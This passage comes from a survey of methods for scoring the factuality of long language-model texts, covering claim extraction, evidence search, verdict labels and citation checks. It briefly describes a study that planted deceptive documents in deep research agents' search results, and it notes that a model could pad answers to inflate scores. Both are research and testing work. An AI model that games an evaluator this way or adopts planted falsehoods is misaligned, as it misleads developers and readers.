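RefChecker and TriQua reach the same score here, but their verifiers receive different inputs. RefChecker's verifier judges "France has a population of 64.5 million" without the year or the exclusion of the overseas departments. A source that includes those departments will give a higher figure, so the verifier might reject a correct statement. TriQua puts the triple and its qualifiers into one search query. Its verifier then judges them together and marks any wrong words. Finally, a program counts the triple and each qualifier as separate units and fails every unit that contains the marked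 words.

This method gives partial credit for correct qualifiers even when the number they qualify is wrong. If a model gave the right year but a population of 90 million, only the triple would fail. The text would again score three out of four, even though the year and the exclusion are useless without the right number.

Liu and colleagues tested the scores on 157 of the ChatGPT biographies that people had labelled for FActScore. With their main model, TriQua's scores differed from the human ones by 8.2 percentage points on average, compared with 8.5 for RefChecker and 9.0 for VeriScore. The difference rose to 9.2 points when they counted each TriQua fact and its qualifiers as one claim instead of counting the parts separately. But the human scores are shares of atomic facts, which favours any method that counts small units.

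### What to leave out

FEVER's annotators wrote claims to be checked. Besides factual claims, models write opinions, advice, metaphors and fiction, which a verifier cannot sensibly compare with evidence. If the extractor includes such statements, they will usually count as unsupported and lower the score of a text that contains no factual errors.

FActScore could mostly ignore this problem because biographies contain few such statements, but SAFE was meant to evaluate other kinds of text as well. According to Song and colleagues, SAFE first has a model split the text into claims, using FActScore's prompt with a short task description added. The model then replaces vague references in each claim and finally decides whether the claim is relevant enough to check.

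Song and colleagues found several faults in this procedure. The first step extracts nearly everything, including "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". The relevance check in the third step is supposed to filter the list, but it also removes some claims that a verifier could have checked. The extra steps are also slow. GPT-4 took 35 minutes to process 100 claims one after another.

VeriScore filters out unverifiable content during extraction. The model receives one marked sentence at a time, with up to three sentences before it and one after it. If the text answers a question, the model also receives the question. It is instructed to extract verifiable claims from the marked sentence only, and to ignore advice, fiction and subjective opinions. For example, a sentence comparing the plant pigment betacyanin to a superhero's cape should produce no claim.

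To test the filter, Song and colleagues applied it to GPT-4's responses to 200 prompts of each of eight kinds.

| Type of text | Verifiable claims per sentence |
|---|---|
| Stories | 0.03 |
| Responses to prompts that users had sent to ChatGPT | 0.92 |
| Answers to factual questions, some with changing answers | 1.00 |
| Layperson's explanations | 1.71 |
| Answers to history questions | 1.90 |
| Biographies | 2.08 |
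| Answers on well-documented topics | 2.24 |
| Continuations of recent non-fiction books | 2.31 |

The extractor found about one verifiable claim per story, and the stories averaged 34 sentences. In the biographies it found about two claims per sentence, less than half the 4.4 atomic facts per sentence that Min and colleagues counted in ChatGPT's biographies. The comparison is rough because the texts differ, but biographies contain little unverifiable content to filter out, so most of the gap probably comes from VeriScore's larger unit.

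The order of the ratios makes sense, but confirming that the extractor skipped the right statements would require people to mark the verifiable statements in each text.

Song and colleagues also asked three people to compare VeriScore's lists with SAFE's for 120 texts, 15 from each of eight sources. The raters preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements, and in 19 of those the preference was slight. All three agreed on 99 of the texts. But the test favoured VeriScore. To save time and money, Song and colleagues left out SAFE's relevance check, which is meant to remove irrelevant claims, yet they asked the raters to pick the list with the most verifiable and the least unverifiable content. The comparison shows that VeriScore's prompt filters better than SAFE's first two steps, but not how it compares with the whole procedure.

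Many sentences mix fact and opinion, so the extractor can't just keep or drop them whole. Under the TriQua prompt's rules, if a text says that "the innovative Company X" released a product, the model should drop "innovative" and keep the release. If a text says that critics found a film thrilling, the claim to check is that critics praised it. Similarly, for findings and estimates, the claim to check is that a certain source reported them. This makes the claim checkable, but a text could then score well by accurately reporting what unreliable sources had stated.

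Researchers also disagree about what counts as verifiable. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compares two sets of claims extracted from an answer about the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft. The answer ends by predicting that the aircraft's success will depend on various factors, such as its performance in combat. FActScore's prompt turned this prediction into three claims, while VeriScore's prompt skipped it. Hu and colleagues count this as an omission of key information. Leaving the prediction out seems at least as reasonable, because hardly any evidence could contradict it.

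### Making each claim stand alone

FActScore's claim extraction does not replace pronouns, so a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty produces the claim "His notable film credits include The Game." The verifier can often still check such a claim because its prompt names the subject of the biography. Naming the subject helps less when a text discusses several people, and it doesn't supply a missing title, date or place.

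Missing context can cause a verifier to accept a false claim or reject a true one. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze (2024) report in *DNDSCORE* that a verifier accepted the claim that "the sitcom" had Matthew Perry as a lead actor, but rejected it once the sitcom's title was included, because Perry was not the lead in that show. The same verifier rejected "She has appeared in several television series" but accepted it when Susan Sarandon's name replaced the pronoun.

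The simplest way to fix a claim with an unclear pronoun is to put the name back. Tran, Mai and Le (2026) illustrate this in *CREDENCE* with a sentence saying that Albert Einstein published the theory of special relativity in 1905 and received a Nobel Prize in 1921. A model splits the sentence at "and", and the second claim begins with "He". A program checks that every name in the original appears somewhere in the list of claims, and the list passes because the first claim contains Einstein's name. A further check looks at each claim by itself and flags the pronoun. The program then copies the name into the second claim.

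A full name does not always identify a person, because several people may share it. According to Wanner and colleagues, Molecular Facts, a method from 2024, deals with this by first prompting a model to list whatever is ambiguous in a claim, then giving it the list and prompting it to rewrite the claim to remove the ambiguities. The method is meant to add as little detail as possible, since each added detail could be wrong. It cannot help with a biography that merges two people with the same name, because each claim may be true of one of them.

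Wanner and colleagues use an invented biography of the film director Quentin Tarantino to show how added context can change a score. One sentence calls him one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema, though he was born decades later. The claims are slightly shortened here.

| Method | Claims that the verifier judges | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Split only | He was a director. He worked in 1930s cinema. He was highly influential in directing. | 2 of 3 |
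| Split, then add context | Tarantino was an influential 1930s director. Tarantino worked in 1930s cinema as an influential director. Tarantino was highly influential in directing in the 1930s. | 0 of 3 |
| Add context, then split | Tarantino is an American filmmaker. Tarantino was an influential director. Tarantino worked in 1930s cinema. Tarantino was highly influential in directing. | 3 of 4 |
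| DnDScore | The three short claims from the first row, with the longer versions as background | 2 of 3 |

When a model adds context after splitting a sentence into claims, it copies the wrong decade into every claim, so one error counts three times. When it adds context first, the new sentence mentions that Tarantino is an American filmmaker, and splitting turns that description into a separate claim. If several sentences include the same description, the text gets credit for it each time.

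DnDScore, a method proposed by Wanner and colleagues, keeps each claim separate from its context. For each sentence, a model produces a list of short claims and a standalone version of each in a single request. The verifier then judges whether each short claim is true against the reference document, with the standalone version as background. The background shows who or what the claim is about, and the verifier should not judge the background itself.

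This keeps a true claim from being marked false because of a mistake in its context. In one example, the short claim is that a man began his wrestling career. The standalone version identifies him as Fuerza Guerrera but gives him the real name of another Mexican wrestler. The standalone version failed when judged alone, while DnDScore accepted the short claim. If the biography itself contains the wrong name, the evaluator should count the error once, when checking the claim about the name, and not again in every claim that repeats it.

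Verifiers can also miss errors in the added context. In one example, the model described Prince Daniel as a sibling of Prince Carl Philip of Sweden to make clear which Prince Daniel a claim was about, but Daniel is Carl Philip's brother-in-law. The verifier accepted the longer claim, and Wanner and colleagues present it as a case in which context helped.

Wanner and colleagues ran these methods on biographies by 12 language models, using the same small verifier throughout. They got the following average scores from the same texts:

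| What the verifier judged | Average score |
|---|---|
| Short claims from the usual splitting method | 33.0% |
| Short claims from the DnDScore prompt | 35.9% |
| Standalone versions of those DnDScore claims | 47.7% |
| DnDScore's short claims, with the standalone versions as background | 51.6% |
| Claims split from sentences with context already added, with those sentences as background | 61.5% |

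Adding context to the DnDScore claims changed about 16% of the verdicts from false to true and about 3% from true to false. Nearly half of the changes to true involved a claim in which a name had replaced a pronoun, so many of the original rejections were probably mistakes. But without human verdicts on the same claims, the table can't show which score is closest to the truth. A verifier might also be more likely to accept a claim after reading it stated confidently in the context.

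VeriScore and TriQua add the context while they extract the claims. This takes fewer requests, but the model can only use the text it is given. VeriScore gives its model at most three earlier sentences, so the model could miss a person introduced before them. For long paragraphs that do not answer a question, Song and colleagues therefore also include the paragraph's first sentence. TriQua processes long texts in pieces and gives the model the previous piece along with the current one. It also instructs the model to complete comparisons. For example, if one textbook is described as having "more code examples", the model should look for the book it is compared with and add that as a qualifier.

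### One paragraph, several scores

A made-up paragraph shows how the three choices interact:

> Marie Curie was the greatest scientist of her age. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 with her husband, and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912. Her notebooks are still radioactive. Anyone who wants to see them should wear gloves.

The paragraph has one factual error, since Curie won the chemistry prize in 1911. The first sentence is an opinion and the last is advice, so a selective extractor would skip both. It still has to read the first sentence, which is the only one that gives Curie's name. With the name restored, the rest of the paragraph yields six small claims:

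- Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics.
- Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903.
- Marie Curie shared the Nobel Prize in Physics with her husband.
- Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry.
- Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1912.
- Marie Curie's notebooks are still radioactive.

An extractor that keeps each event whole would produce only three claims: one for each prize, with its details, and one for the notebooks. The score depends on these choices, even if the verifier makes no mistakes:

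| Extraction | Supported claims | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Small claims, including the opinion and the advice | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| Small claims, without the opinion and the advice | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Whole events, without the opinion and the advice | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Small claims without the opinion and the advice, but with "she" and "her" left in | 0 of 6 | 0% |

The first row applies if the verifier marks the opinion and the advice as unsupported, and the last row applies if the verifier rejects every claim whose subject it can't identify.

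The list also shows why small claims are hard to keep separate. The claim about 1903 has to name the prize, so it repeats the claim before it. If Curie had never won the physics prize, the first three claims would all be wrong, and one error would remove half of the score.

### How extraction goes wrong

Hu and colleagues looked at cases in which a fact-checking system judged a text correctly as a whole but incorrectly after splitting it. They found four kinds of extraction error, shown here with shortened versions of their examples:

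| Error | Original text | What the extractor produced |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Because of Imran Khan's criticism of President Macron, France cancelled the visas of 183 Pakistanis and deported 118. | The two actions, without the reason for them |
| Ambiguity | Robert Koch discovered the bacterium that causes tuberculosis in 1882. | "Robert Koch discovered the bacterium," among other claims |
| Over-splitting | An answer about the Su-57 that opens with a disclaimer | "I am an AI language model," among other claims |
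| Changed meaning | Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. | Four claims that these men did not found these institutions |

These errors can move a score in either direction. Ambiguity often lowers it because the verifier can't find matching evidence, but it can also raise it, as in the example of Matthew Perry's sitcom. Over-splitting adds trivial claims, which usually raise the score, and a model could exploit this by padding its answers. Omission can remove the part of a sentence that most needs checking. In another of Hu and colleagues' examples, a text claims that other countries have proved US regulators wrong to withdraw approval of hydroxychloroquine for COVID. The extractor reduced this to "Other countries have proved something", which is true of almost any countries.

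Changes of meaning are especially troublesome when they make a false statement true. In *DecMetrics*, Huang (2025) describes a hypothetical biography with a wrong birth date that the extractor replaces with the right one. The verifier then accepts the claim, and the writer's error goes uncounted. In the Curie paragraph, an extractor that wrote 1911 instead of 1912 would raise the score from 83% to 100%. FEVER's annotators could alter facts freely because each altered claim got its own label, but an extractor has to copy false statements exactly, even if its underlying model could correct them.

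To see which prompts cause which errors, Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the extractions. They checked 100 of its judgements and agreed with 83%. FActScore's prompt is meant to extract the smallest possible facts, so it led to far more over-splitting. VeriScore's was more likely to leave out context because it targets only what a verifier can check.

The prompts also produced very different numbers of claims. On long answers from Microsoft's Bing Chat, GPT-4o mini extracted an average of 58 claims per answer with FActScore's prompt and 23 with VeriScore's. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, these averages rose to 73 and 28. Changing the extraction model may therefore change an evaluator's scores even if the prompt stays the same.

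### How accurate extraction is

Evaluating an extractor takes more than one measure. Huang proposes three. Completeness measures whether the claims, taken together, imply the original text. Correctness is the share of claims that the original text implies. The third, semantic entropy, measures how much the claims differ from one another. A program puts two claims in the same group if either implies the other, and then calculates

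−Σ *P* log *P*,

where *P* is the share of claims in each group. Four unrelated claims form four groups and score log 4, or about 1.39. SAFE's four claims about Longwood House all belong in one group and score zero.

An extractor that returned the original text unchanged would score perfectly on completeness and correctness but zero on entropy. However, longer texts tend to score higher on entropy simply because they contain more claims. None of Huang's three measures directly tests whether a claim stands alone. According to Liu and colleagues, Claimify, a 2025 framework, does test this, along with whether claims follow from the text and how much of the text they cover.

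Liu and colleagues tested RefChecker, VeriScore and TriQua for the first two of these properties, using the same large model, Qwen3.5, to extract claims with each method. Qwen3.5 and GLM-5 then judged the results. On biographies, at least 99.1% of each method's claims followed from the text and at least 97.3% stood alone. The methods differed more on 200 GPT-4 answers to LongFact questions, which cover subjects such as psychology and virology. Each range in the table shows the results from the two judges.

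| Method | Claims extracted | Follow from the text | Stand alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 5,198 | 90.6–92.9% | 91.3–92.4% |
| VeriScore | 10,686 | 95.7–97.0% | 96.8–98.0% |
| TriQua | 10,032 | 98.1–98.5% | 94.2–95.4% |

TriQua was the most faithful to the text, while VeriScore's claims were the most likely to stand alone. Liu and colleagues read some of VeriScore's claims and found that it sometimes added information that was not in the source. Wanner and colleagues' examples show the same tension, in that a model that does more to make claims complete is more likely to make something up.

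TriQua extracted about 50 claims per LongFact answer, so even at these rates a typical answer would have about one claim that the text does not support and two or three that do not stand alone. The judges also make mistakes, and Liu and colleagues use the judges' verdicts to compare methods, not to replace human labels.

These two tests can't detect omissions because they only cover the claims that an extractor produced. RefChecker found nearly as many claims as the other methods in the biographies but only about half as many in the LongFact answers, even though it splits facts more finely. It probably left out much of the more abstract material.

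Bouchard and colleagues did look for omissions when they checked their own extractor by hand. Two of the researchers read 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 responses. All but one of the claims (99.8%) matched the response, though 13 of the accurate ones (3.2% of the total) needed the surrounding text to make sense. The extractor missed only three claims. These results are encouraging, but every response was about a single well-documented subject, such as a person, a chemical element or a mountain. An extractor has few chances to confuse one subject with another in such texts, so its error rate may well be higher on reports that compare several people, studies or events.

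## Finding evidence and judging each claim

After listing the claims, an evaluator needs evidence to judge them against. FEVER's annotators wrote their claims from Wikipedia pages, so Wikipedia usually covers the subject, and a checker mainly has to find the right sentences. A language model can write about anything, so an evaluator can't know beforehand whether a given source covers the subject. LLMpedia's *Factuality Evaluation* includes GPT-5-mini's articles on 2,010 subjects. Wikipedia has no page for 733 of them (36%), and for those the audit relies on selected web sources.

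The source, the search method and the amount of text the verifier reads can each change the verdict on a claim, even if the verifier stays the same.

### Wikipedia, snippets or whole pages

FActScore searches a fixed copy of Wikipedia. The search takes few resources because it runs locally, and it is repeatable because the text doesn't change between evaluations. This works well for the biographies Min and colleagues evaluated. However, if Wikipedia barely covers a subject, even true claims about it will lack support.

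SAFE and VeriScore search Google instead. In SAFE, a language model writes a query, reads the results and uses everything found so far to write the next query, for a set number of rounds. VeriScore uses the claim itself as the query and collects up to ten results. Its verifier receives only the title, link and snippet (the short extract shown with a search result) for each one, not the full page.

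Song and colleagues had annotators mark which search results supported or contradicted a claim. The top result did so for 35.6% of claims, results six to nine for 27% to 29%, and the tenth for only 13.3%. The top result alone leaves nearly two thirds of claims undecided, so it is worth reading well down the list.

Search snippets work best for checking claims that read like encyclopedia sentences. Song and colleagues read 80 claims with the search results for each, and the supported claims usually matched a snippet in wording or meaning. For example, one claim was that Indigenous women in Australia were not fully enfranchised until much later, and a snippet gave 1962 as the year they gained the right to vote.

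Claims that connect two facts are harder to verify. One model wrote that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No snippet mentioned both stuffed tigers and the Meiji era, so the verifier marked the claim as unsupported. Other claims are too broad for any single passage to confirm, such as the claim that Germany is maintaining its competitive edge in a rapidly changing world.

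*FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) downloads the whole page behind each search result. These pages average 7,054 words, compared with 24 for a snippet. A program splits the pages into chunks and selects those whose words best match the claim, so that the verifier doesn't have to process all the text. FEVER's first baseline narrowed its search in much the same way, but only within Wikipedia. On the open web, the page with the answer may be behind a paywall, or the only pages available may be unreliable.

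### One claim, two sets of evidence

Wan and colleagues use the claim that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015 to show the effect of reading whole pages. VeriScore's search returned ten snippets with growth figures for the wrong periods or markets, and the verdict was "not enough evidence". One snippet gave 8.5% for the last quarter of 2023, another gave 17.9% for all mobile phones in the last quarter of 2010, and a third gave a forecast for 2015 alone.

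FaStfact's search found a page with a table of annual sales, and its verifier calculated the growth rates:

| Year | Smartphones sold (millions) | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 296.65 | |
| 2011 | 472.00 | 59.1% |
| 2012 | 680.11 | 44.1% |
| 2013 | 969.72 | 42.6% |
| 2014 | 1,244.74 | 28.4% |
| 2015 | 1,423.90 | 14.4% |

The verifier concluded that the evidence refuted the claim, which was also the human verdict. But its reasoning was poor. It rejected the claim because growth varied from year to year, whereas "27% annually" would normally mean an average. The average annual growth rate over the five years is

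(1,423.90 / 296.65)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 37%,

so the claim is wrong on that reading too. The verifier's argument, however, would also have led it to reject a correct claim of 37%. Whole pages gave it the right numbers, but it still had to interpret the claim correctly.

The sources in the evidence also disagree. One of VeriScore's snippets reports a forecast by the market research firm IDC that smartphone shipments would grow 9.8% in 2015, to 1.43 billion. The table has almost the same total for 2015 but a growth rate of 14.4%, because the two sources start from different figures for 2014. A claim that the market grew by about 14% in 2015 would pass against the table and fail against the IDC forecast. Part of the difference may be that one source counts shipments and the other sales, but a verifier that sees only one of them has no reason to check for this. FEVER avoids such conflicts between publishers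 by using a single source.

### Checking claims faster

Searching for evidence on every claim is slow. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical response with 14 sentences and 23 claims. VeriScore needs 14 model calls to extract the claims, 23 searches for evidence, and another 23 model calls to judge the claims. This takes about 100 seconds, which is a serious problem for a developer who wants to score thousands of responses during training.

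FaStfact saves work by extracting claims from large chunks of text instead of single sentences, and by skipping the search for claims that the model judges from memory with high confidence. Wan and colleagues call this second step pre-verification. The model labels each claim as it extracts it, using "supported", "non-supported", "irrelevant", "likely supported", "likely non-supported" or "unsure". The evaluator accepts one of the first three labels if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold, and searches the web for all other claims.

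Wan and colleagues illustrate this with a short biography of Rabbi Chaim Malinowitz. The model's confidence that he was an Orthodox rabbi is 90%, so the evaluator accepts that claim without a search. It searches for evidence on the other two claims, about the year of his death and the congregation he served, because the model's confidence in them is only 20% and 50%. The verifier then finds one claim refuted and too little evidence to judge the other.

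Wan and colleagues compared FaStfact with earlier evaluators on 400 responses to questions from five datasets, running every evaluator on the same underlying model. The scores below combine the share of supported claims with a measure of whether the number of claims is right. The score based on human annotation is 0.792.

| Evaluator | Score | Difference from human score | Tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|
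| FaStfact | 0.780 | −0.012 | 5,615 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | +0.107 | 22,848 |
| FActScore's method with Google Search | 0.919 | +0.127 | 7,893 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | +0.168 | 49,622 |
| FacTool | 0.987 | +0.195 | 4,480 |

FaStfact used about a quarter of VeriScore's tokens and a ninth of SAFE's. FacTool, an evaluator from 2023, used even fewer tokens, but its score was the furthest from the human score.

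FaStfact's accuracy result is weaker than it looks because its errors on different datasets partly cancel out. Its score was 0.155 too high on biographies and 0.115 too low on a set of open-ended questions and essays, and the average difference across the five datasets was about 0.07. The comparison also favours FaStfact because the annotators produced the human answers by correcting its output. They left most of its claims unchanged, so another evaluator that split the text differently would look less accurate for that reason alone.

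The table also doesn't show that using whole pages caused the improvement. If the main problem with snippets were that they left true claims unconfirmed, the snippet-based evaluators should have given scores that were too low, but they all gave scores that were too high. Differences in how the evaluators extract claims may be a larger cause. SAFE's claim count was off by an average of 14 per response, compared with about three for FaStfact.

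Token counts don't capture the drawbacks of pre-verification. A claim that passes this way has no supporting source, whereas FEVER gives no credit for a "supported" verdict without the right evidence. The checker may also make the same mistakes as the writer, especially if both are versions of the same model. The probability threshold does little to prevent this, since a model can assign a high probability to a common mistake.

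VeriFastScore saves time while still searching the web. It uses each sentence of the response as a query, so the search can start before any claims are extracted. It then puts all the snippets, about 186 for an average response, into a single prompt with the response. In one call, a small model lists the verifiable claims and labels each one supported or unsupported. Rajendhran and colleagues trained this model, a version of Llama 3.1 8B, on about 9,000 responses that VeriScore had already processed.

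VeriFastScore is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore overall, and 9.9 times as fast excluding search time. Its scores correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80 for individual responses and 0.94 for whole models. The two methods agree much less on individual claims. VeriFastScore gave the same verdict on 66% of VeriScore's claims, gave a different verdict on 17.6%, and missed 15%. When both methods found a claim, they disagreed about it roughly one time in five. A developer could reasonably use VeriFastScore to rank models, but it would be a poor tool for identifying which sentences to correct.

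Some of this disagreement arises because searching for claims and searching for sentences find different evidence. Only 17% of the web addresses that VeriScore found by searching for claims also turned up in the searches for sentences. In a test on a broader set of responses, VeriFastScore used VeriScore's evidence instead of its own and matched 71.6% of VeriScore's verdicts, and the correlation rose to 0.87. These figures measure agreement with VeriScore, whose verdicts are sometimes wrong, and a model trained to copy them will learn some of the mistakes.

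### What "not supported" can mean

VeriScore and VeriFastScore give only two verdicts, although Song and colleagues started with three. They had three annotators judge 320 claims against VeriScore's search results, with these outcomes:

| Verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 176 | 55% |
| Contradicted | 9 | 2.8% |
| Inconclusive: the results do not settle some part of the claim | 128 | 40% |
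| Inconclusive: some results support a part of the claim and others contradict it | 7 | 2.2% |

The three annotators were fairly consistent, agreeing unanimously on 82% of the 50 claims they all judged. Because so few claims were contradicted, Song and colleagues merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into one "unsupported" label. In their tests, language models also did worse when choosing among three verdicts than between two.

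The merged label makes it hard to tell how accurate a text is. In this sample, the evidence supports 55% of the claims and contradicts 2.8%. The share of true claims could be anywhere from 55%, if none of the inconclusive claims are true, to about 97%, if all of them are. The annotators saw the same snippets as the verifier, so the inconclusive group is large partly because the evidence was short. But checking against other sources can also leave many claims unverifiable, as in LLMpedia.

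An evaluator with two labels treats all of the following cases alike:

| What happened | Example | Is the writer at fault? |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is false and the evidence contradicts it | 27% annual smartphone growth, judged on whole pages | Yes |
| The claim is false but the search missed the proof | The same claim, judged on snippets | Yes |
| The claim is true but the knowledge source doesn't cover it | Facts about little-known people that Min and colleagues confirmed outside Wikipedia | No |
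| The claim is too vague to look up | A journal published "a systematic review" on nicotine in 2019 | Perhaps, unless the extractor dropped the title |
| Sources disagree | 14% smartphone growth in 2015 | Unclear |

A developer whose model often contradicts good sources needs to fix the model. But if most of the unsupported claims come from failed searches, the evaluator needs fixing, and training the model to raise its score could teach it to avoid obscure subjects.

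In FEVER, some claims are labeled "not enough information," and a checker has to predict that label. A checker that gives this answer because it missed the evidence is marked wrong. In a long-form evaluation, no one has labeled which claims lack evidence, so the checker answers "not enough evidence" whenever its search finds nothing decisive. If the search was poor, that answer lowers the score of the model that wrote the text.

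FaStfact keeps more detail. Its verifier labels each claim "supported", "refuted", "conflicting evidence", "not enough evidence" or "unverifiable". The last label is for opinions and ambiguous claims that the extractor should have skipped, and the evaluator drops them before it calculates the score. It then merges the remaining labels other than "supported" into "non-supported".

FaStfact's results also show how merging labels can make an evaluator look more reliable. Wan and colleagues found that its verdicts matched the annotators' exact labels on 85.3% of claims, and that agreement rose to 92.9% after merging. For biographies, it rose from 68.7% to 87.5%. So on nearly a fifth of the biographical claims, the evaluator and the annotators agreed that the claim lacked support but not on why. Reporting the separate counts next to the merged score takes no extra work, though the split between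 the labels is less reliable than the total.

### When the text cites its sources

Deep research agents usually attach citations to their reports, so an evaluator can open the cited page instead of searching for evidence. This makes the check more like FEVER, with the agent's citations in place of stored evidence. However, the check shows only whether the cited evidence entails the claim, not whether the claim is true. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) calls the first attribution and the second factuality.

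A claim can be correct even when its citation doesn't support it. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of AI-written investment research, includes examples of both incorrect and correct claims with failed citations. One report states that the UK's competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, and cites the regulator's page on the case. The page gives the closing date as 3 November, so the claim is wrong and the citation doesn't support it. Another report correctly gives the price of Synopsys's acquisition of Ansys as $35 billion, but the cited link doesn't work, and a web archive has no record of it. A verifier that searched the web would accept this second claim, while one that checked the citation would reject it. Across the reports, 10% to 20% of claims could not be verified from their citations.

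The opposite case, in which a source fully supports a false claim, is harder to notice. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) created such cases by choosing a false conclusion for each of 100 research tasks and generating convincing documents that argued for it, in the style of papers, news stories, blogs or social media posts. When they inserted one of these documents into the search results of several deep research systems, an average of 54.7% of the reports adopted the false conclusion, while none did without the document. If a report cites the planted document accurately, the false claim will pass a citation check.

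| | The claim is true | The claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| The cited source supports it | An accurate, well-sourced claim | A false conclusion taken from one of Zhu and colleagues' documents |
| The cited source doesn't support it | The price of Ansys, with a link that never existed | The date on which the Amazon investigation closed |

Zhu and colleagues used documents that were more deceptive than most web pages, so the 54.7% does not estimate how often ordinary reports go wrong. As a remedy, they had a second agent check the finished report claim by claim, using a search that could still return the false document. This reduced the number of false conclusions but did not eliminate them. Long-form evaluators check claims in much the same way, so a bad source that misleads the writer may mislead the evaluator too.

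Because a citation can fail in several ways, some evaluations report several measures. *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports* (Wu, 2026) introduces ClaimProbe, which splits a report into claims and compares them with the evidence the system retrieved. It separately measures hallucination, misattribution (crediting a claim to the wrong source), citation hygiene and coverage of necessary facts. Wu found that strong systems could misattribute claims and leave out key evidence while their rubric scores, which grade a report against general criteria, stayed stable.

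Wu also built a report writer, ClaimWriter, which extracts facts from the sources, arranges them under an outline and drafts each section from claims linked to their sources. Swapping it into three existing systems, with everything else unchanged, reduced hallucination by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5. This suggests that many unsupported claims came from the writing step rather than the search. But ClaimProbe checks reports against the retrieved evidence, so a report that repeated a false document could still score well on its hallucination measure.

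Citation checks also miss claims that have no citation. According to *DeepResearchEval* (2026), most existing benchmarks for long reports have this gap. Suppose a report makes 100 claims and cites sources for 40 of them, and the sources support 36 of those. Its citation accuracy is 90%. Deleting the four bad citations but keeping the claims would raise citation accuracy to 100% without making the report more accurate. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, 2026) therefore measures unsupported statements separately, along with whether each statement needs a citation. Citation accuracy in that study ranged from 40% to 80% across systems, and even the deep research modes that cited sources thoroughly left many statements unsupported.

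The main argument for checking citations anyway is that a reader can repeat the check. Rasheed and Banerjee (2026) point out in *From Fluent to Verifiable* that reading a generated report is quick, but tracing each sentence to the passage behind it is slow. They want developers to design systems for such audits and propose four measures: how much of the report is linked to evidence, whether those links are sound, whether the report discloses contradictions between sources, and how much effort an audit takes. The first would expose the trick of deleting citations, and the third would help with one-sided sources. By contrast, a verdict on whether a claim is true may depend on a web search that returns different pages next month. Such verdicts are also hard for people. In *DeepFact* (2026), unassisted specialists judged only 60.8% of a set of test claims correctly.

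Automatic citation checks also make errors. *Autonomous Research Agents* cites a 2024 benchmark on which even models trained for the task levelled off at an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of about 80% when deciding whether a source supports a claim. Current models may well do better, but part of the difficulty lies in how people and models write. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) notes that automatic checkers for scientific citations inherited FEVER's method of retrieving evidence and then classifying the claim, and that they treat the citing sentence as the claim. That sentence may combine several statements, describe the source's findings from a different angle, or include information that the source was never meant to support. The paper proposes rewriting the sentence before searching the cited paper, so that the checker looks only for what the citation is supposed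 to show.

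## When splitting text into claims helps and when it hurts

Evaluators split text into claims for two purposes. The first is to get a finer score, such as the share of claims that the evidence supports. The second is to judge the whole text more accurately, on the theory that a verifier makes fewer mistakes when it checks one small claim at a time. If one of a biography's ten claims has a wrong date and the rest are supported, the finer score is 90%, but the correct verdict on the whole text is "not supported".

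Most experiments on splitting measure the accuracy of verdicts, because their datasets have one label per text. They show that splitting can make verdicts worse, but a method that gives worse verdicts can still give good scores.

### The same method on short claims and long responses

Hu and colleagues ran one checking procedure with and without splitting. Without splitting, they used the whole text as both the search query and the statement to verify. With splitting, they ran a separate search for each claim, and the verifier gave each claim a probability of being supported. The text passed if the harmonic mean of these probabilities was above 0.5. One doubtful claim can make the whole text fail, because low values pull the harmonic mean down sharply. For example, three claims at 0.9 and one at 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.7 but a harmonic mean of 0.3.

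The table compares whole texts with texts split into claims by FActScore's method. The short texts are Wikipedia claims from WiCE, averaging 34 tokens, and the longer ones are ChatGPT responses from FELM, averaging 67. Of the three verifiers, AlignScore was the weakest and GPT-4o-mini the strongest, though all three are now old. Balanced accuracy averages a verifier's accuracy on supported texts with its accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing gives 50%. F1 combines precision and recall on the supported texts.

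| Texts | Verifier | Balanced accuracy, whole | Balanced accuracy, split | F1, whole | F1, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.8 | 56.9 | 40.8 | 42.7 |
| WiCE | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 71.1 | 72.3 | 59.9 |
| FELM | AlignScore | 50.9 | 54.5 | 45.9 | 64.3 |
| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 56.3 | 48.1 | 67.5 |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 57.9 | 71.6 | 54.3 |

On the short claims, splitting hurt MiniCheck badly and helped AlignScore a little. Hu and colleagues argue that a strong verifier can already handle a short claim, so splitting it adds errors and brings little benefit, while a weak verifier gains more from judging simpler claims. The same pattern appeared in milder form on a set of short political claims.

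Splitting the FELM responses into claims raised MiniCheck's F1 by 19 points but barely changed its balanced accuracy. The main effect was to make MiniCheck more lenient. It accepted 81% of the supported responses, up from 38%, but caught only 32% of the unsupported ones, down from 75%. The published recall figures imply that 99 of the 184 responses are supported, so a verifier that always answered "supported" would have an F1 of 70.0, higher than MiniCheck's 67.5 after splitting. GPT-4o-mini became stricter with splitting, accepting 47% of the supported responses instead of 79%.

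Part of this contrast may come from how the two verifiers used evidence. MiniCheck compared a text with one search result at a time and kept the highest score, so a whole response could pass only if a single result supported all of it. Splitting the response allowed different results to support different claims. GPT-4o-mini could already combine evidence this way because it read the results together. Verifier strength may therefore matter less than the table suggests.

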